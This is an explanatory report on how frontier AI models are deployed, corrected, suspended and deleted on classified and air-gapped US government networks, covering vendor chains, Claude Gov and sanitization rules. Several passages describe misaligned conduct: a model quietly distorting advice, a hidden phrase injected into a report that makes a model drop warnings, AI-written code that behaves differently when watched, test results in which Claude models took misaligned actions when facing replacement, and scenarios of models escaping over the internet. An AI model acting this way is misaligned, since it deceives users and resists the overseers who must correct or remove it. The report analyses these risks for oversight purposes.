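# Updating or removing frontier AI models on classified and air-gapped government networks

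## Where frontier models run on classified networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Most people reach these models over the internet, on computers the developer owns or rents. The United States government also runs them on classified networks, which hold secret or top-secret information and have no ordinary connection to the internet. Like other software, models turn out to have faults after delivery. A model may give unreliable answers or follow instructions an outsider has hidden in a document. It may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer and users did not intend. Someone then has to repair the model, stop it or remove it from the network, and the usual ways of doing so depend on an internet connection.

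A model on a classified network consists of a file of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and the software that runs them. To answer a question, a server loads the weights into the memory of its chips, turns the user's text into numbers, computes a result and turns that back into text. The developer has no part in this process, so a copy of the weights works as well in a guarded government building as in the developer's own data centre. Any faults in the copy remain until someone changes the file or the software around it.

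Engineers call the missing connection an air gap. The term describes only the network's border. A classified network can still link many sites and users to one another, although none of them can open an ordinary website. Data cross the border only by routes that officials have approved.

### The networks and their grades

The US government classifies sensitive information at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon uses separate networks for different levels of work. It uses NIPRNet (the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) for unclassified work, SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) for secret work, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) for top-secret intelligence work. New tools often go through testing on NIPRNet before they move to SIPRNet and JWICS, according to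 The Vanguard USA's summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED, *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026).

"National security system" is a legal category for US government systems used for intelligence, military or classified work. These systems follow their own security rules, and the category can include unclassified military systems.

The Pentagon also assigns an impact level to cloud computing, where an agency rents computing power from a provider. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, defines the levels. The table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

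| Impact level | Data the cloud may hold | Usual connection for military users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy protects | NIPRNet |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data of national security systems | NIPRNet |
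| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or another approved private circuit |

The numbering has gaps because DISA folded levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains. Pentagon announcements also mention an "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guide stops at secret, so it lists no requirements for level 7, and outsiders know less about top-secret deployments than about secret ones.

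At level 6, the provider must run the service on infrastructure dedicated to government use and separate from the machines that serve its other customers. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes such a cloud as an enclave of SIPRNet, in which the equipment for processing data, storing it and administering the service connects only to SIPRNet. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version. When an engineer changes the commercial service, someone with clearance must therefore make the same change separately to the classified copy.

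The Pentagon's best-known AI service, GenAI.mil, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to military and civilian staff, but only at level 5, for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Because it is an unclassified service, the speed at which it gains or drops a model is weak evidence of how quickly models can be added or removed on SIPRNet.

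In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for its classified networks. All eight are to deploy AI at levels 6 and 7, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). The list does not reliably show what was running at the time. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

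### The parties behind one answer

Of the companies on that list, OpenAI develops models, Oracle mainly rents out computing, and NVIDIA makes chips. There are usually several companies between a model's developer and its users. The best-documented case is Claude, which became available to US intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024, well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), customers reached Claude through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Amazon's SageMaker, a managed service for running models. Anthropic likewise describes Claude inside Palantir workflows on classified networks, and special Claude Gov models on Amazon Web Services infrastructure.

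Suppose an analyst on such a system asks for a summary of the week's reports about a foreign port.

- Anthropic, the developer, trained the model and supplied the weights. It does nothing at the moment of the question.
- Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, supplies the servers that hold the weights and compute the answer.
- Palantir, the integrator, makes the program on the analyst's screen. A program of this sort finds the reports, joins them to the question in one long text, sends that text to the model and displays the result.
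- The agency decides who may use the system and with which data, and accepts the risk of running it.
- The analyst reads the summary and acts on it, or notices that something is wrong.

Integrators are in the chain partly for commercial reasons. Companies that had already mastered the public sector's contracting requirements had an advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), and Palantir and Amazon were among the few that held a level 6 accreditation. DISA's guide allows one company's software to run on another company's cloud. The software company inherits the cloud's security strengths and weaknesses and is contractually responsible for the cloud provider. This settles who is responsible for a badly secured server, but it is much less clear that it settles who is responsible when a model on a secure server gives bad advice, because the guide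 covers cloud security and not the behaviour of models.

The chain also splits the ability to correct errors among several organizations. An analyst who sees a bad summary usually cannot tell whether the model's weights, the integrator's instructions to the model or a faulty report caused it. Anthropic could retrain the model but has no login on SIPRNet. The cloud provider's cleared staff can reach the servers but probably could not retrain the model. Palantir can send the question to a different model if one is already installed. Some chains are shorter. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models directly in its own government clouds, and an agency that builds its own tools there needs no integrator.

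### How a model gets onto the network

**An isolated cloud region.** A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. Microsoft has three regions for secret work, more than 500 miles apart, and separate facilities for top-secret work. Oracle says it operates ten regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for top-secret and special access programmes (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Microsoft put GPT-4 into its top-secret cloud in May 2024, after about 18 months of work, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'*. Officials still had to accredit the model before it could be used. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, would not predict when they would finish, because "the government has a say" (DefenseScoop, 2024, *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for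 Pentagon use*). By January 2026, GPT-5.2 was in both Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds (Microsoft, 2026, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*).

Reports of that launch differ on whether the customer can alter the model. Chappell told DefenseScoop that the government could fine-tune it, which means training it further on the customer's own data. Defense One reported that end users could not train the model because it was air-gapped. An air gap alone does not prevent fine-tuning, since the necessary weights, data and chips can all be inside it. The two statements may both be true if an agency's engineers can fine-tune the model and ordinary users cannot. Once an agency has fine-tuned its copy, a corrected model from the developer will lack that fine-tuning, so someone has to repeat it and test the result.

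A provider can deliver the cloud as an appliance installed on government premises. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* describes Google's product as a cloud in a box, physically disconnected from the internet, with everything needed to run virtual machines and AI services. According to Google Cloud, Google Distributed Cloud is authorized in the US for level 6 and top secret, and a separate air-gapped appliance is authorized for level 6. DISA's guide allows for both government and commercial owners and operators of equipment on government premises, and it also covers equipment in the field (the "tactical edge"). An agency with ten disconnected appliances has to correct the model on each one, perhaps at ten different sites.

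**A model inside a contractor's product.** The agency buys a tool that includes a model as one of its components. The prominent example is Palantir's Maven, a military data-analysis system that used Claude until the Pentagon moved it to other models. This arrangement overlaps with the isolated region, since the weights may still sit in a cloud region, but here the agency's contract is with the contractor that built the product. Users know the product's name better than the model's, so a warning about a particular model version has to reach someone who knows which products contain it.

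Allied governments have made similar purchases, though less about them is public. In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's Communication and Information Agency had bought air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, including its classified workloads. The system had not yet been integrated, and Google did not name a model. The UK's Ministry of Defence had signed a similar deal with Google some months before, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*. France chose a domestic developer, Mistral AI. The armed forces ministry gave it a three-year framework agreement, overseen by the ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* dates the agreement to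 16 December 2025. Mistral said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure, as Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The agreement does not establish that Mistral's models handle classified French data, because state-owned servers are not necessarily classified and the agreement also covers bodies such as the navy's hydrographic service. Unlike NATO's arrangement, however, it does not rely on a foreign cloud provider.

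### What correction depends on

A developer that serves a model from its own cloud can correct it without involving many outside parties. It can monitor at least some of the traffic for problems. When it changes the weights or filters on its servers, every user's next question goes to the corrected model. If it has no fix ready, it can restore an older version or cut off access.

The claim to test is that a model on a classified network is harder to correct than that. Correction there depends on five conditions.

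1. *News of the fault reaches the operator.* A fault that outsiders find in the public model has to come to the attention of the people who run the classified copy. A fault that shows up inside may itself be classified, and then the developer may never hear of it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in 2026 that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).
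2. *A fix can cross the gap.* Someone has to carry new weights or software over the border and install them on every copy.
3. *Officials can approve the fix quickly.* They accepted the risk of one particular system, and a changed model may not be that system any more.
4. *Users can do without the model in the meantime.* Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports. An operator in that position pays heavily for switching off.
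5. *Someone has both the power and the duty to act.* In the same court filing Anthropic denied having any "kill switch". If that is right, the power lies with the provider, the integrator or the government, and it is a further question whether any of them has to use it.

The claim can hold without all five failing. If nobody can deliver a fix, the fault remains however quickly the fix could be approved, and moderate delays at several steps add up. Reliance on the model differs from the other four because it determines whether the operator can do without the model while waiting for a fix, rather than delaying the fix itself.

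Running a model on a classified network also has advantages. A government that controls the servers can stop the model without asking the developer, and it may know its users better than a public service does. Isolation also makes some flaws less dangerous and less urgent to fix, because outside attackers cannot easily get in to exploit them. Chappell argued for isolation on the grounds that anyone connected to the internet must always defend against people probing the system.

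Isolating the network does not reduce the risk of misalignment in the same way, because the cause is in the model's weights, which are brought onto the network. The obvious defence is to test the model before deployment, and Anthropic pointed out in its filing that the Pentagon has the chance to do so. But a model that behaves well in tests can still behave badly later. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, described a similar danger in code written by an AI agent, which could run normally on NIPRNet and do something malicious on SIPRNet. He was commenting on WIRED's allegation that the contractor Accenture had let such an agent loose on NIPRNet. Accenture rejects the allegation, but Williams's point does not depend on whether it is true.

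Researchers might find, months after a public model's release, that it quietly distorts its advice in certain situations. A classified copy with the same weights would very likely do the same. By then it may have summarized intelligence and helped draft military plans, using data the researchers cannot see. The developer could withdraw the public version the same day, but the classified copy would keep answering questions until someone inside the network learned of the problem and was able to stop it.

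## Government versions and their distance from the public models

A government copy of a model may have the same weights as the public version, and therefore the same faults. Sometimes the developer trains the government's copy further, removes safeguards around the public model, or agrees to different rules of use. The government's copy can also stay unchanged while the public service moves to newer versions. Any of these differences makes it harder to predict the government copy's behavior from tests of the public model, or to repair both with one fix.

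### What makes Claude Gov different

The best-documented government version is Anthropic's Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work. Many of the ruling's technical details come from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not dispute.

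Government versions differ from the public models first in their weights. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a custom version fine-tuned for classified networks. Developers train public models to decline some requests, and these models may refuse to work with documents marked secret, which intelligence analysts handle all day. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the government models "refuse less" when working with classified information and better understand intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security.

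The safeguards outside the model itself also differ. Anthropic's commercial service has software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that cannot affect the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also agreed to a looser usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. According to the court, as of January 2026 the policy let Pentagon users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to replace those two prohibitions with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy, so changing it affects what users may do but not how the model behaves.

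Claude Gov also stays as delivered until someone replaces it, while Anthropic has kept releasing public models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov does not name the public version it made the government models from, so a researcher who finds a fault in one public Claude model cannot tell from the announcement how closely Claude Gov is related to that model.

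### Military versions on GenAI.mil

A product's name is poor evidence that its model has been retrained. When ChatGPT Mil launched on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, officials described it as "tailored to warfighter needs". Vincent reports that the features they listed were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks), all of which can run on the same weights as the public ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the portal as part of Gemini for Government, a product Google offers across the federal government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

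If the weights are the same, most findings about the public model's reasoning and knowledge should hold for the military product. Safety findings are less certain to hold because they may depend on filters, standing instructions or the tools available, all of which a government service can change without retraining the model.

### Why tests and fixes may not carry over

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Government lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly against Anthropic, but the court attributed them to the CDC's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, and told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved".

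The CDC had a version of Claude made for a different kind of user than the Pentagon's. Its refusals were a real problem for CDC staff, but they were weak evidence about the Pentagon's model because Anthropic had trained that model to refuse less. Likewise, research showing that commercial Claude reliably declines to help with a dangerous task does not show that Claude Gov also declines.

The obvious remedy is to test the government version itself. The cloud providers and the Pentagon both help test a new Claude model before it goes into operational use there. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. It does its own testing beforehand and claims that Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as its other models.

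The same tests may give different results, however. A model trained to refuse less will probably score differently on a test of refusals, and someone has to decide which differences are intended. Anthropic also notes in its complaint that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To compare two versions, a tester must therefore run each prompt many times and compare how often each version fails.

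Developers' tests also don't cover every possible use. Anthropic told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. If a contract permitted that use, the Pentagon would have to do its own tests because it could not rely on Anthropic's.

Outside researchers find many of the faults in public models, but they cannot do the same for Claude Gov because Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to evaluate a model with the Department of Energy in a top-secret environment. Such testing requires cleared people and secure computers, though, so the number of testers who can take part is much smaller than for public models.

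Fixes have a similar problem. If researchers found that a phrase hidden in a report made Claude leave out the report's most important warning, Anthropic could add a filter for the phrase to its public service. The filter would protect commercial users at once, but Claude Gov has no safeguard that can intervene, so Anthropic's partners would have to build one into their own software.

Anthropic could instead retrain the public model until the phrase had no effect. But the corrected model would lack the government training and might bring back the refusals that Claude Gov was made to avoid, so Anthropic would have to repeat that training or apply the correction to Claude Gov directly. Further training can weaken the effects of earlier training, so the resulting model would need retesting for the original fault and everything else.

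The distance between versions can also protect the government, because a frozen copy does not have faults that first appeared in later public models. An operator who hears of a fault in "Claude" or "ChatGPT" therefore has to check first whether the local version has it.

### How long new models take to arrive

A government model's age is easier to measure than its behaviour, as long as the dates when it was announced, authorized and came into use are kept separate. A provider *announces* a model when it says publicly that the model is, or will be, on government servers. An official *authorizes* the model by accepting the risk of running it. The model is *in use* once staff can work with it.

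The three do not always come in that order. Claude Gov was in use at the Pentagon about three months before its public announcement, which Nextgov/FCW covered in *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (June 2025). By contrast, the Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026 without saying when it would arrive, according to a report carried by the Pentagon's Joint Tactical Networking Center. Staff got it on 31 August, 203 days later.

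The table measures the time from public release to the best-documented government date for several OpenAI models.

| Model | Public release | Government date | Time since release | Status on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 7 May 2024, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | 420 days | Announced, not yet authorized |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026, Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds | 35 days | Announced as available; use by agencies not stated |
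| GPT-5.6 | Early July 2026 | By 4 August 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise for government, unclassified | About 4 weeks | Authorized service, open to agencies |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil, unclassified | More than 7 weeks | Announced, not yet in use |

The 420-day and 35-day figures measure different jobs, so they don't show a twelvefold improvement. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reports that Microsoft spent 18 months building the first version of its service for classified US government work. That work, which the 420-day figure reflects, began before OpenAI released GPT-4. With GPT-5.2, Microsoft was adding a model to an existing service, and it attributes the "accelerated release timeline" to customers' requests. The 35 days are the better guide to how long a new model now takes to reach the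 classified cloud, although they come from one launch by one company and exclude any wait for an agency's approval.

The two rows for GPT-5.6 show how much the gap between public and government versions depends on the service. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) dates the public launch to early July. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by 4 August agencies could use the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorized under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Yet on 31 August a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop only that GenAI.mil users would "soon" be able to chat with GPT-5.6 Terra. A recent model on a government portal also may not be the developer's best. The same person called Terra OpenAI's "most advanced model", but OpenAI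 had launched it as a cheaper companion to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some delays come mainly from disagreements over terms of use rather than from engineering. Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. They never agreed on the terms, and Claude was absent when ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal (Fortune, 2026).

### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a schedule with suppliers "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The Pentagon is to treat the ability to meet this schedule as a primary criterion when it buys models.

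Under this wording, a supplier could argue that it has enabled deployment once the model is on the government's servers, even if officials take another two months to authorize it. Users, and anyone waiting for a repair, do not benefit until the model is authorized.

Public evidence on whether the Pentagon meets the target consists of a few cases. GPT-5.2's deployment missed it by five days even on the generous reading, but this is weak evidence of the order's effect because the model was already 29 days old when Hegseth signed. Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on GenAI.mil in April 2026 after users had worked with a preview for several weeks, so whether it met the target may depend on whether a preview counts as deployment. GPT-5.6 Terra's deployment on GenAI.mil clearly missed the target, and the air gap cannot explain the delay because that portal is unclassified.

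The starting date may also become less meaningful. Under a voluntary framework created by President Trump's executive order, developers can give the government certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. If officials used that time to test the government version, they could in principle authorize it on the day of the public launch.

### Fast arrival and fast repair

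A quick route for new models should help with repairs. A developer that corrects a model by retraining it has to deliver new weights, which can take the same route as the last model. If Microsoft can add a model in 35 days, it can presumably add a corrected one in about the same time, or less if the change is small. Hegseth's strategy also requires systems whose components the Pentagon can replace at commercial speed, which would make it easier to replace a faulty model.

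But the 35 days start once the model is finished. Where the government uses its own version, the developer must first make the corrected variant, and the public model's release date doesn't show how long that takes.

A new model has arrived once the first users can reach it, but withdrawing the old one isn't complete until every product has stopped using it. A provider can add GPT-5.2 to a classified cloud and leave its predecessor running for years if an agency has built tools around the older model and does not want to test them again. Adding the new model would meet the 30-day target even if the older one was faulty and still in use.

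Two events in 2026 roughly illustrate the contrast between public and government models. In June, Anthropic abruptly disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a US export control order, Cyprus Mail reports. In March, the Pentagon had given its own components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Officials chose this deadline partly to allow for a smooth transition, so it does not show how quickly the Pentagon could have acted in an emergency. It does suggest that they expected removal to take much longer than the 30 days they want for new models to arrive.

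The Pentagon's incentives also favour deploying models over fixing or removing them. Hegseth's strategy calls for monthly reports on the speed of deployment but sets no deadline for correcting or withdrawing a faulty model. It bases decisions about retiring AI tools mainly on usage and contribution to missions, and a popular model with a subtle fault could do well on both. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

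Faster delivery can increase the need for repairs, because the sooner a model reaches the government after its public release, the more of its faults will be found after it is already in use there. GPT-4 had been public for 420 days when Microsoft announced it for the top-secret cloud, so researchers and ordinary users had more than a year to find its faults. GPT-5.2 had been public for only five weeks. GPT-5.6 became available for government work only weeks after one of its models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack, according to Kelley.

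## What it means to update, suspend or remove a model

An operator who learns of a fault in a classified model can respond in many ways, from adding a sentence to the model's instructions to burning the drives that held it. The table lists these responses roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Intervention | What changes | Who has to act | Does anything have to cross the air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
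| System prompt or filter | The standing instructions sent with each question, or a program that blocks certain questions and answers | Integrator or agency | No, if staff inside can write it |
| Serving software | The program that loads the weights and computes answers | Cloud provider | Usually, as a patch |
| Added adapter | A small file of extra numbers that adjusts the model's behaviour | Developer, or agency engineers who can train models | Only if someone trains it outside |
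| New weights | The model itself | Developer makes them, provider installs them | Yes, unless the agency retrains the model inside |
| Return to an earlier version | The model itself | Provider or integrator | No, if someone kept the old copy |
| Suspension | The model stops answering but its weights stay | Agency, integrator or provider | No |
| Deletion of weights | The working copies disappear | Provider | No |
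| Deletion of backups and derived models | The means of restoring the model disappear, as do models trained from it | Everyone who holds a copy | No |

In the earlier example, a phrase hidden in a report makes a model leave out the report's most important warning. The integrator could add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to list every warning. This is quick but may not work, because the fault is in the weights, which the instruction doesn't change. A filter that blocks reports containing the phrase is more dependable, though an attacker could get round it with a different phrase. Replacing the serving software would help only if the fault were in that software.

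An adapter can change how the model responds to the phrase, and it is easier to deliver than new weights because it is much smaller. But engineers train an adapter for one set of weights and generally have to retrain it when those weights change. New weights can correct the fault in the model itself, but the developer usually has to make them outside the network. Going back to an earlier version is faster but brings back that version's own faults. Operators who keep old versions for this purpose have more copies to find if they later want to remove the model.

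An operator can suspend or delete a model using staff and equipment already inside the network, and only repairs depend on anything outside it. The air gap therefore slows repairs much more than it slows suspension or removal.

### Suspension, replacement and removal

*Suspension* stops a model from answering while its weights stay in place. The agency can withdraw users' access, the integrator can stop sending questions to the model, or the provider can shut down the program that runs it. Shutting down the program is the most thorough option, because an integrator controls only its own product, and another contractor's tool may use the same copy of the model. Suspension is easy to reverse, so it suits a suspected but unconfirmed fault.

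*Replacement* moves users to another model. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, reports that a swap takes minutes and quotes a source close to Palantir as saying "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". That is plausible for a model already on the network and approved to run. Otherwise the new model has to cross the air gap and pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid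 AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

*Removal* ends the use of the model and deletes its weights and copies from the network. The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude was planned as a gradual removal, with Claude staying in use until a replacement was ready. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models and engineers at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

A gradual removal makes sense when the dispute is about contract terms, as it was with Claude. It is riskier when the fault is misalignment, because the model keeps working for months after officials have decided not to trust it. During that time, a model that summarizes internal documents could easily come across plans for its own withdrawal. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that, in tests, some Claude models were motivated to take misaligned actions when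 they faced replacement and had no other recourse. These results are limited evidence about a deployed chatbot, which has few ways to resist, but they are a reason to suspend a misaligned model before looking for a replacement.

### When a model counts as removed

A provider that deletes a faulty model from its servers has not removed it if backup tapes still hold the weights. Restoring the backup would bring back the model with its fault, and an engineer could do this by accident while recovering from an unrelated failure.

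Developers make a similar distinction between retiring a model and deleting it. Anthropic had already committed to preserving model weights when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commitment, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, covers all publicly released models and those in significant internal use, for at least the company's lifetime. It isn't clear that this includes Claude Gov, which Anthropic never released to the public. But if a developer keeps its own copy, the model still exists after a government removes it from a network, and the developer can supply it again.

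A smaller model trained on the first model's outputs is a harder case. Engineers train such models to get similar performance from cheaper hardware. If the original left warnings out of its summaries, the smaller model may do the same because it learned from those summaries. The smaller model contains none of the original's weights, so deleting the original would not remove any fault it learned. The last row of the table therefore includes derived models. Finding them requires a record of the data used to train each model on the network.

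Removing a model doesn't require deleting the software it wrote, because that software isn't itself a model. The software can keep running after the model is gone, however, and it may contain flaws. Ordinary testing should catch most of the mistakes if the model was merely unreliable, but if it was misaligned, reviewers have to look for flaws that it may have tried to hide. They can do so only if someone recorded which code the model wrote.

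An agency may also call a model "removed" while keeping everything it needs to restore it. It might have good reason to do so, since Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that a judge could order defence agencies and contractors to undo much of that removal. Under the definitions here, a model is suspended if its weights are still on the network, ready to load.

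The Pentagon's orders leave some of these cases open. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic". That plainly covers Claude, but it is doubtful that it covers a contractor's own model trained on Claude's answers, or a program Claude wrote.

### Erasing the weights and keeping the records

Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the drive until something else overwrites them. Security specialists use the term "media sanitization" for making stored data infeasible to recover. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in a draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* for the US standards agency NIST, describe three levels:

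- *Clear* overwrites the storage that users can reach, which protects against simple attempts at recovery.
- *Purge* defeats even state-of-the-art laboratory methods but may leave the drive usable.
- *Destroy* defeats the same methods and leaves the drive unusable.

Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives, which have spare storage that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive offers its user 900 gigabytes but has 1,024, and old data may be anywhere on it. Cryptographic erasure is faster. If the drive held only encrypted data, the operator can destroy the key, often in a fraction of a second, and nobody can read the remaining data. This method fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup. For rented cloud storage, it may be the only workable way to purge data, because the customer can't access the physical drives.

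NIST released the final guidelines in September 2025 and replaced most technical details with references to other standards, including those of the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems, and the rules for classified drives are stricter. Overwriting cannot declassify a drive, and a cleared drive can be reused only in its original classified environment, according to a Pentagon checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025). The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires the agency's staff and contractors to disintegrate solid-state drives or burn them at more than 500°C. Cutting the power is enough only for certain kinds of memory that lose their contents without it. Shutting down a server therefore erases the weights from its working memory but leaves the stored file, which can be loaded again.

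These rules are meant to keep secrets from leaking, not to stop a model from running. If a drive stays inside the classified network, an operator can make the model unusable by deleting every copy and making sure nobody restores one. Burning the drives gives more certainty, but it destroys any other data on them. In a shared data centre, that may include other customers' data, so the provider may prefer to erase only part of a drive, although partial erasure is harder to check.

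However, some AI models are federal records, which agencies can destroy only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), AI software is a record if agency staff or a paid contractor wrote it for the agency, or if the agency has changed a commercial product so much that its code is unique. Unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT is probably not a record.

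An agency could therefore delete a standard commercial model without a records schedule, but it would probably need one for a copy that its own engineers had substantially retrained. Claude Gov falls between these two cases, because Anthropic made it for government customers but sells it as its own product. The National Archives has a general schedule that covers software developed in-house but none for data kept solely to train AI, so an agency that wants to destroy such data has to get its own schedule approved.

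A model's outputs are often records even when the model is not. Prompts and answers that staff save and use for official business probably count, and so do usage logs that an agency captures for an investigation. These records help when a model turns out to be faulty, because investigators need to know whom it misled. They also need the weights to reproduce the fault, so deleting every copy at once could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise system owners to consult records officials before erasing anything. A reasonable compromise is to delete the model from the network and keep one encrypted copy offline, with the key held by someone who doesn't run the service. The agency should then say openly that a copy exists.

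### Why outsiders cannot verify deletion

Staff who destroy a drive can inspect the remains. After a clear or purge, they can check whether the tool finished and reported any errors, and then sign a certificate. These checks cover only that drive. They can't rule out other copies, and a missed copy works as well as the original. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its information is, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of its media.

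That assumption is doubtful even for people with full access. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find all their uses of Anthropic's products and report them through an online form. Breaking Defense noted that software companies often build on each other's products, so a user may not realize that an application relies on Claude. The Pentagon was therefore relying on reports from companies that might not know all the places they used Claude.

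Outsiders are less able to confirm a removal because they can't enter the network or count its servers. Anthropic says it can't see its models after the Pentagon deploys them, so it would have to take the government's word that they were gone. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, reserved the right to exempt mission-critical activities from the removal order, according to CBS News. The Pentagon could therefore announce that it had carried out the order while exempted copies were still running.

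The public can't verify that a developer has deleted a model from its own cloud either, since the company could keep a copy on any drive it owns. Users of a public service can at least see that the model has stopped responding, but outsiders can't confirm even a suspension on a classified network.

### Does isolation already contain the model?

One might object that slow correction matters little on an air-gapped network, because the operator has time to correct a model that can't get out. In many of the worst scenarios, a misaligned AI uses the internet to copy itself to other computers, break into outside systems or recruit people to help it. A model on an air-gapped network has no ordinary way to do any of these things.

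Kahn's account of how the Pentagon used Claude supports the objection. She told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and appeared only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment. It wasn't connected to "effectors", so it could not issue a command to a weapon. CBS News reported that commanders would have to remove Anthropic's AI from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That report is consistent with Kahn's account, because a model can summarize documents in such a system without controlling anything.

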